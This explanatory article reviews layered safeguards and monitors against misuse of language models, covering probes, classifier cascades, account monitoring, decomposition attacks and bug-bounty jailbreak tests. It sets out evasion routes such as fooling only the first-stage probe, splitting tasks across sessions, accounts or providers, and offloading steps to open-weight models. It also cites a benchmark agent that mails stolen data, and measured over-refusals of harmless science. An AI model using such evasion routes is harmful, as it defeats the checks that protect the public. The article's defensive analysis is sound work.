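Averaging the probe's scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. If 15 tokens in a row score −4 and the next one scores 8, the last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. In use, the probe keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

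The second problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Suppose two exchanges open with the same general question about chemistry, but one stays harmless and the other turns to weapons. Ordinary training penalizes the probe for calling the opening harmful in the first exchange and for calling it harmless in the second. The probe therefore learns to give the opening a 50% probability of being harmful, even though it is plainly harmless.

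The solution is to weight the penalty at each token according to the score there:

loss = Σₜ vₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights vₜ add up to 1, and the highest scores get most of the weight. The temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 4. The weights are then about 0.03%, 0.03% and 99.9%, so the third score almost entirely determines the penalty. The penalty is tiny if the exchange is harmful, despite the low scores for its innocent opening, and heavy if the exchange is harmless, because the third score is then a confident false alarm. Real use has the same asymmetry, because one flag is enough to interrupt an answer.

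On about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, the best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It beat the small first-stage language model and nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them helped most. Probes that read only some of the layers did worse.

However, these were old attacks that had not been adapted to this probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Scientists would have been affected most if the probe had been used to refuse requests, but these false positives need not affect them much when it is only a first stage.

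### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

In the final system, the second stage is a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system adds its score to the probe's:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Keeping the probe's score is useful because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their rankings of the red-team exchanges agreed less than those of two separate language models, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining two language models, which takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for combining the scores on the same data they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well. Yang similarly found that, for AI agents, adding a different kind of check helped more than adding a second judge.

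Adding the scores also means that a high score from one can be cancelled only by a strongly negative score from the other. Anthropic doesn't publish its cutoff for refusal, but suppose it were 0. If the probe's score is 4, the classifier's score has to be below about −4.9 to clear the exchange, but if the probe's score is 1, a classifier score below about −1.2 is enough.

However, an attacker can get past the combination by fooling only the probe, because the classifier never examines an exchange that stays below the probe's threshold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, argues that this is hard because disguising text is much easier than manipulating the model's internal activations. That is plausible for people who can use the model only through a chat window or an API and never see the probe's score. The system depends on this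 assumption more than any other, and the 1.4% result on old attacks doesn't test it. The better evidence is that red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the complete system less often per attempt than in any of its predecessors.

The design explains at least the low compute use. With a probe in the first stage, c₁ is close to 0 and only 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, so average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 on the same scale. This roughly eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

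### What the costs and refusal rates compare

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design with newer training so that they could compare all four systems:

| System | Computing cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
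| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The much-quoted 40-fold saving is measured against the single exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. Against the rebuilt 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic also estimates that the added cost is about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, compared with the original 23.7%. The saving is large by any of these measures, but the two percentages refer to different guarded models, and the same safeguard adds a larger percentage when the model it guards is cheaper to run.

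The improvement in refusals is less clear. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, under a classifier for chemical weapons only. The 0.05% was the share flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, under classifiers that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore happened before Anthropic added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe, or came from differences in how it measured refusals.

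Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it as a share of all traffic. Some of the refused exchanges may have been harmful, so the rate for harmless ones could be a little lower.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has used a two-stage design since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on a computer. As in the GPT-5 system, the first stage checks for a subject, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for harm. An attacker therefore can't avoid the second stage just by making a biological question sound innocent; he has to hide that it is about biology. Because the first stage also flags harmless work on the subject, OpenAI has to run many more second-stage checks and rely almost entirely on them to tell safe requests from dangerous ones.

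With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, and it kept them for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when a classifier detects a pattern that may lead to harmful content, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the user gets the rest after a noticeable pause. OpenAI uses this method only for higher-risk uses, and it has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

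All Astra conversations also pass through the older two stages, which now cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. Several topic classifiers, some of which read activations, run in parallel, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second stage. This catches more than a single classifier would but requires more second-stage checks. The second stage is a model that reasons about the case, as it was for GPT-5. OpenAI reports that this monitor performed about as well in offline tests as the one it used for GPT-5.5.

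The two companies' designs have become more alike. Both check activations first, then use a language model for doubtful cases. OpenAI also trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to try to keep its layers from failing together. This should remove one shared cause of failure, though some requests may still be hard for every layer.

The blocked categories include work that many honest researchers do, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested how well OpenAI's safeguards distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include answers that the model itself kept too vague to be useful,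 so they describe the whole stack and not the classifiers alone.

### Where the line falls in cybersecurity

Anthropic has extended the probe and classifier to cyberattacks. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 run a probe on all traffic and send flagged conversations to a language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. Anthropic says it gave the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological weapons as Opus 5.

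Cybersecurity is harder to cover with a written list of rules, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports gains in several kinds of coding, which make the model more useful to both groups. According to NeuralTrust, any user may ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because people who search there are more often attackers. Vetted defenders can apply to have such blocks lifted. The rule is crude, since an attacker can read the source code of open software as easily as anyone, but a classifier can apply it far more reliably than it can detect a user's intentions.

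Changing what the classifiers are meant to block can affect the number of refusals more than any improvement in the classifiers. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered on 5% of FrontierBench, a coding benchmark, down from 42%. The new rule on source code probably explains much of the fall. GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never triggered on the benchmark. Even 5% is a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for weapons across all of Sonnet 4.5's traffic, so the average refusal rate for all users can be a very poor guide to the rate for people whose work is close to what the classifiers block.

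## What does monitoring between the layers add to blocking?

A classifier that refuses requests has to catch every harmful one, because a single miss may give the attacker what he needs. A monitor can be less accurate when the attacker needs many answers. It only has to recognise one of his requests before he has finished, provided the developer can then cut him off. This is the main argument for monitoring suspicious traffic as well as blocking it. The strength of this argument depends on how many requests the harmful project takes and whether the developer can tell that they come from the same person.

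### Redwood's biology service

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, made an early version of the argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written at about the start of 2024, when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current models. Redwood assumed that skilled users might go on jailbreaking models and asked how a company could still sell access to one with dangerous knowledge of biology. It considered a small team without leading experts that wants to build a biological weapon and keeps getting stuck. To help such a team much, the model would have to give the equivalent of many hours of advice, which Redwood estimated would take hundreds of requests and possibly thousands.

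Under the proposal, the company leaves biology out of its main model's training data, then trains a second version on the missing material and sells access to that version separately. Customers prove who they are, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price, which covers the monitoring and discourages casual use. The identity check matters most to the argument because it makes a second account hard to get.

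Several automated monitors look for dangerous requests and jailbreak attempts. Redwood wants them to differ from each other. One might use a weaker model, another might read only the answers, and others might read a paraphrase or a version with random passages removed. A monitor that sees less of the text is generally less accurate but can be harder to fool, because the attacker doesn't know exactly what it will read. Biology specialists then read the traffic that the monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total, and possibly a random sample of the rest. Users they find working on a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model permanently lose access.

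The threat of a ban severely limits how much an attacker can practice. In the earlier calculation, an attacker who could solve three layers one at a time needed about 30 attempts. If the monitors notice 5% of attempts, he has about a 21% chance of making all 30 unnoticed.

### The arithmetic of catching someone once

If the monitors notice each dangerous request with probability p, and the project takes n requests, the chance that they notice at least one is:

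1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Redwood's example, the company can afford to have people read 0.1% of all requests. With that limit, the monitors pick out a competent attacker's dangerous requests only 5% of the time, and the weapon takes 100 requests:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = about 99.4%

A filter that stopped one dangerous request in twenty would be nearly worthless, but a monitor with the same detection rate catches almost everyone. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though:

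| Requests from one account | Detection rate per request | Chance of catching the user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 30 | 5% | about 79% |
| 10 | 5% | about 40% |
| 5 | 5% | about 23% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 10% |

Redwood is least sure of its assumption that misuse takes many requests. It considers the possibility that 1 to 30 would be enough, because the model occasionally has a very good idea or points to exactly the right source. Redwood doubts that this would help a weapons project much, but concedes that the disagreement may be decisive. The assumption also gets weaker as models improve, if one long answer can replace twenty short ones.

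The last row of the table shows that if a good disguise cuts the detection rate from 5% to 0.1%, the company misses about nine attackers in ten, even when each sends 100 requests.

Spreading the work across accounts has a similar effect. Suppose the attacker divides his 100 requests equally among 20 accounts that the company can't link. About 15 of the accounts finish unnoticed. The company will still almost certainly catch at least one, but this does little good because it can't connect that account to the others. Even if every ban takes effect immediately, the attacker collects about 86 of his 100 answers and can get the rest with a few more accounts.

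The formula also assumes that each request has an independent 5% chance of being detected. This overstates the defender's chances, because a disguise that works once will often keep working. Suppose half of all attackers have the disguise that cuts detection to 0.1%, and the monitors detect the other half's requests 9.9% of the time. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the company catches only about 55% of attackers. Varying the monitors should make lasting disguises rarer, which may well help more than raising the average detection rate.

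A flag also has to lead to action in time. If the attacker can send 50 more requests while the flagged one waits for review, only a flag among his first 50 requests can stop him, and the chance of stopping him falls to about 92%. If he can send 90 more, it falls to about 40%. Redwood suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for review.

The 99.4% figure is the chance of catching a single attacker, so if 200 people tried, about one would succeed on average. Redwood proposes watching for the attempts themselves. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into weapons projects that used the model, the company would have to shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable.

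Redwood thought it would be acceptable for monitors to miss more misuse in cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. Keeping misuse below 100,000 requests might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million. The assumption that the model isn't far better than human hackers was easier to accept for GPT-4 than it is for the models of 2026. Identity checks are also harder to impose for cybercrime, because the company can't move programming to a separate service as it can biology.

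### What reaches the reviewers

The catch-once argument holds only if someone recognises the real case among the false alarms. If a service receives one million requests a day and its monitors have a false positive rate of 0.1%, its reviewers get about 1,000 harmless requests a day. If ten requests a day are real misuse and the monitors flag 5% of them, the reviewers get one real case every two days, so about one flag in 2,000 is real.

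At five minutes per flag, this work would occupy about ten people full time, and each of them would see a real case roughly once in three weeks. With real cases that rare, reviewers are likely to start clearing flags too quickly. If they wrongly clear half of the real cases, the effective detection rate drops to 2.5% per request, and the chance of catching someone over 100 requests drops from 99.4% to about 92%. So monitoring still works with fairly careless reviewers, but only if the project really takes 100 requests.

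Account-level monitoring can reduce how much reviewers have to read. Suppose the million daily requests come from 100,000 users who send ten each, and one of them is an attacker who works for ten days. Over those ten days, the monitors flag about 10,000 harmless requests. If reviewers open an account only after its third flag, they have about 15 harmless accounts to read, and the attacker still has about an 88% chance of reaching three flags. However, waiting for the third flag delays detection. On average, it comes at the attacker's sixtieth request, when he already has more than half of what he wanted.

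This calculation assumes that false flags are spread randomly across all users, but in reality they concentrate on particular people. A virologist whose harmless requests set off the monitors 5% of the time produces the same record as the attacker. The accounts with three flags would therefore include many specialists, and reviewers couldn't distinguish them from the attacker by counting flags. Vetted access would settle many of these cases.

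Academic tests tend to allow far more false alarms than a large service could handle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) lets each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. On a million harmless conversations a day, that would allow up to 100,000 false alarms.

### Recognising a sequence of requests

Counting flags works only if single requests look at least a little suspicious. Some attacks are visible only across a sequence of requests, and researchers were looking for ways to detect these before chatbots became widespread. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) examines image classifiers that customers query over the internet. An attacker who wants such a classifier to mislabel a slightly altered picture usually has to submit thousands of similar pictures and watch how the labels change,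 and that series reveals the attack even though no single picture does.

Their defence is "stateful", meaning it keeps a record of earlier queries. It stores each of an account's recent pictures as a list of 256 numbers, produced by a neural network that gives similar pictures similar numbers. When a new picture arrives, the defence finds the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

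Chen and colleagues counted how many accounts an attacker would have to open if the service cancelled one at each detection. One standard attack was detected 288 times on average before it succeeded, and another 6,377 times. The best attack that they adapted to the defence was still detected 97 times, and it succeeded in 76% of trials. To avoid detection on a single account, that attacker would have to wait for old pictures to drop out of the service's record. If the record covered 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year. If the service instead kept the last 10,000 pictures, getting past the defence would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended service.

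This is a more modest aim than preventing the attack, but a more useful measure than a detection rate, because it can be compared with the price of an account. Chen and colleagues also proposed delaying the cancellation by a random number of queries, so that the attacker can't easily tell which picture led to it.

Later work, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), was less encouraging. A defender can respond by treating less similar queries as related, but then more harmless sequences look like attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) and derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of such defences.

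Only part of the method applies to language models. The attacks on image classifiers needed pictures that resembled one another, but someone planning a crime may ask questions that have little in common except their purpose. A monitor has to infer that purpose, which it can't do by measuring similarity alone.

### Harmful tasks split into harmless parts

In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses the case to show how little evidence of harm a filter may have, since many people ask about fireworks for harmless reasons. Whether or not the man chose his questions to avoid a refusal, an attacker can deliberately avoid one by splitting a harmful task into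 parts that each look innocent, which researchers call a decomposition attack.

To measure how much an attacker gains this way, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a safeguarded model refuses, that a weak unrestricted model can't answer, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. About 1% of the questions they generated met these criteria, which left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all. An attacker who split the questions into parts and used a weak model to combine the replies got 50.6% right. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but the weak model alone did no better than guessing.

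The split requests were also hard to detect one at a time. Brown and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3, a small open classifier, reached 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. After training on examples of these same attacks, it reached 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.76 on split requests.

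Judging a user's requests together helped, but how much it helped depended on the design. Reading only the most recent requests fails when an attacker surrounds the harmful ones with enough harmless ones to push them out of view. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model read them together. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, presumably because recognising a plan in 30 separate requests takes more reasoning than scoring one. Even then, an attacker who added enough harmless requests could raise the false positive rate of every classifier tested.

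By October 2026, monitors were doing much better on tasks that an attacker splits within a single conversation. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 AI agent transcripts and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. A monitor that read the whole conversation up to each message had an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks and flagged 95.6% of them, within the 10% limit on false positives.

But the flags often came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late to help. The monitor with the AUC of 0.96 placed its first flag inside the window in at most 16.6% of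 the harmful transcripts. A monitor that was given the same text but judged only the agent's actions did so in 43.3%, and the best monitor did so in 49.5%.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because in their setting a flag ends the conversation. In a monitored zone, an early flag only starts closer observation, so much of what they count against the monitors would be an advantage there. They also found that when the agent refused at the first harmful step, action-based monitors on most models still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. These flags are false alarms for a filter, because no harm was going to follow, but a refused attempt is among the best evidence available to someone reviewing the account.

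The transcripts are synthetic, and one model wrote both the agents' messages and the simulated results of their actions. Pramod and colleagues say that good scores on them are no evidence of how monitors would perform against an intentional adversary. The results are best taken as an upper estimate of how well these monitors would do against someone who knows about them.

### Looking across sessions and accounts

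An attacker can also put each part of the task into a new conversation, so that a monitor that reads one conversation at a time never reads the parts together. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested how much this helps. They gave nine models two harmful projects, already divided into parts. The average attack success rate was 18.7% when the parts came in one message, 26% over several messages and 37.4% in separate sessions. An attack counted as a success if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The effect varied widely between models, and for two of them splitting the work made no meaningful difference.

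Their proposed monitor, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of what a user has obtained. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. The system then records every session as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each listed component that the session produced, and combines the rows:

inventory = s₁ OR s₂ OR … OR sₙ

A component that appears in any session stays in the inventory. With four components on the list, a session recorded as 1000 and a later one recorded as 0010 combine to give 1010, or two out of four. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of any attack. Repeated or unrelated sessions don't change the inventory, so the attacker can't dilute it as he could a summary of recent requests. He also gains little by inventing an innocent reason for each request, because Magnet records what he received, not the reason he gave.

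The design's weakness is that old entries never expire. A web developer who builds login pages and writes code for sending email may slowly collect half of a phishing kit without doing anything wrong. Letting old entries expire would help her, but it would also help a patient attacker. Magnet can recognise only attacks that the experts have listed.

Isak and Dressman assume that all the sessions belong to one user ID, but real attackers don't always use only one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. They cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers gave Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

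The 2026 monitor works in stages:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request into a list of numbers and places it in a cluster with similar earlier requests from any account.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests and drops duplicates.
4. If a new request is suspicious enough, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

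Comparing a request with the clusters takes much less computing than comparing it with every earlier request, so the check adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Like the cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, the system runs its more compute-intensive model on only a few cases, but here a request can become suspicious because of what other people have asked.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated attacks in which one model divided a hacking exercise among helpers that didn't know the overall goal. They hid the attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% while refusing the same share of harmless conversations. To catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor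 had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9%.

These gains are real, but a product couldn't use the monitor this way. It would wrongly refuse 1.47% of conversations, or 14,700 in a million, which is about thirty times the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its weapons classifiers on live traffic. Attacks also make up far less than 1% of live conversations, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. Its judgments seem more useful for deciding which groups of accounts to examine than for refusing anyone.

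Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions for two months, knowing the full design and seeing the scores. They found that an attacker could delay the closer check by scattering related requests over neighbouring clusters, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters instead of one. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try many variants of it, and the variants resemble each other even when they come from different accounts. An attacker who disguises tasks very carefully can still partly succeed.

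### Ways around one provider

All these methods become weaker when the developer sees less of the attacker's work, and the simplest way for an attacker to hide work is to open many accounts. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues note that each new account takes effort and may need its own payment method, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a nonprofit that publishes security standards, recommends limiting how fast each user can send requests and also capping total use, because per-user limits don't stop a group acting together. Where a service has no reliable identities, OWASP suggests using network addresses or features of the user's device instead. An attacker can change both, so these checks hinder him more than they identify him.

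He can also divide the work among providers. If he sends 20 requests to each of five providers, and each provider has a 5% chance of noticing any given request, then each has about a 64% chance of catching him. At least one of the five will almost certainly catch him, but the others will go on serving him unless that provider tells them. Isak and Dressman didn't test an attacker who picks the most compliant model for each part of a task, but they suspect that this attack may be stronger than theirs.

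Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious problem. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, and modest further training can remove its safety training. Redwood says its proposal doesn't help with such models at all. Even an open model too weak to do the whole job reduces the number of requests that a provider sees. If it can handle 90 of the 100 steps, the attacker brings only the ten hardest to the monitored service, and the chance of catching him falls from 99.4% to 40%. The catch-once argument therefore weakens as open models improve, even if the monitored service doesn't change.

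Some traffic can't be reread later, such as that of the business customers whose text OpenAI doesn't keep. Storing data derived from the text, instead of the text itself, might preserve part of the benefit. Chen and colleagues kept lists of numbers instead of pictures, partly for privacy, and Magnet's inventory needs only a row of ones and zeros for each session. But a reviewer who sees only the row can't check whether the system was right, and a contract that forbids keeping the text may also forbid keeping conclusions drawn from it. The 2026 cross-account monitor is harder to adapt to this kind of storage because its language model has to read the earlier requests themselves.

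Even where the law and the contract allow it, keeping and reading people's requests intrudes on their privacy. With one real case in 2,000 flags, nearly everyone whose messages a reviewer reads has done nothing wrong. Redwood accepts this and thinks companies should tell users that requests to powerful models aren't private, much as an email to a contractor isn't. Reading requests is easier to defend for a biology service whose customers have shown a passport and know the terms than for a general chatbot that people consult about their medical and marital troubles. The catch-once argument is also strongest for the biology service, because its customers can't easily open a second account.

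## How well have layered safeguards held against attackers who adapt?

The calculations above mostly used invented failure rates. Real rates are hard to get because a developer rarely finds out how many people got past the safeguards on its live service. The nearest substitute is a long test in which skilled people attack the safeguards for money and learn from each failure. Anthropic has published results from several such tests, and independent groups have attacked both commercial models and a set of layered safeguards they built themselves.

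### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The first large test used the prototype that would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They worked an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), a figure based partly on hours that testers reported themselves.

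The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got all ten answered. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers in their first report had passed and let them try once more. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key facts drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average unguarded answer.

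None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed more than five, and the best tester passed six across all their reports combined.

These scores are wrong in both directions. Many of the best reports earned points for answers that matched the checklist through sheer length, and Sharma and colleagues believe these answers were often much less useful than their scores suggest. The testers had found the grading easier to beat than the classifiers. But Anthropic paid for an answer as soon as it had half the detail, so testers had little reason to look for attacks that gave more.

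The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak. A strategy that worked on some of the questions, he argued, would also show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs help with many steps and can't check the answers. Their rough model takes the best tester's six out of ten as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a project of ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer to every one would be:

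0.6¹⁰ = about 0.6%

The steps of a real project aren't equally well guarded, though. Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Someone who needs help with only two or three steps may not need a universal jailbreak. Willison's objection is therefore strong for attackers with some expertise and weaker for novices.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against versions of the system with fewer layers:

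| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, request classifier and answer classifier | 0.5% |

The request classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that beat refusal training, and the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. Refusal training itself stopped very few attacks in this test, where the prompts put it at a disadvantage. Testers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, which is probably why even the unguarded model gave useful answers to only 16% of them. A later version of the classifiers did better on the same prompts and refused far less ordinary traffic, but none of the testers had been trying to beat that version, which makes the result less impressive.

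In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four strategies to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, because it needed substantial changes between questions. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

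The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, so the successful jailbreaks may have taken only a small part of that total. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers once it noticed a weakness.

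The public challenge is still more informative about adaptive attackers than Anthropic's automated test, in which the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Some of these attacks were designed to get around classifiers, but they didn't change in response to failure. Participants in the challenge revised attacks that failed and got past the classifiers in less than a week.

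### Did the newer classifiers do better?

For their later tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning single strategies that got passing answers to more than five of eight questions. They divided the number of these by the number of attempts, because some systems had received far more attention than others. The last column below shows how many vulnerabilities testers would have found in each system if it had been exactly as weak as the oldest one:

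| System | Guarded model | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found | Expected at the oldest system's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 13 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 |

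Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the older pair, with less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt. But testers found only 15 serious vulnerabilities across the two systems, two of them in the exchange classifier, which received about a quarter of all attempts. If the systems were equally strong, two or fewer of the 15 would be in the exchange classifier about 25% of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of an improvement.

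The same calculation gives about 11% for the cascade and 15% for the final system. Combining the results for the three newer systems, which all read the request and answer together, gives stronger evidence. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in them, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even the combined result assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't, since one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

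There is almost no evidence that the final system is stronger than the cascade before it. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and they would have found 1.7 at the cascade's rate. The final system's main advantage is that it uses much less computation.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on another result. In about 1,700 hours, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a strategy that got passing answers to all eight questions. Testers had found four for the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find about 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, so they would find none about a third of the time even if the final system were no better.

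The cascade shows that a system may have universal jailbreaks even when bounty testers find none. Testers made 569,000 attempts on it without finding one, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers also found no universal jailbreak in the final system, but that result comes from the same kind of bounty, with about a third as many attempts.

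The tests also differed in ways that make their results harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues think changing the guarded model from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 hardly matters, since earlier work had found that a system's strength depends mostly on its classifiers. That is reasonable for classifiers that read text, but less convincing for the final system, because its probe reads the guarded model's activations and so has to change when the model does.

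For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made serious vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting those attacks.

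The time testers needed to find a serious vulnerability is even less useful for comparing systems. The final system has the longest "minimum discovery time", 30 hours, but testers found only one serious vulnerability in it. The quickest of 13 discoveries in one system will usually take less time than the only discovery in another, even if both systems are equally hard to beat.

None of these tests included account reviews. Anthropic counted attempts only from people whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. At the testers' average pace of about 114 attempts an hour, the person who spent 30 hours on the final system would have made about 3,400 attempts and received more than 170 refusals. On a live service, each refusal would have given the developer a reason to review that account before the attack worked. Attackers can spread the refusals over several accounts,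 but a test without bans doesn't measure how much this would slow them down.

### An open stack that outsiders could take apart

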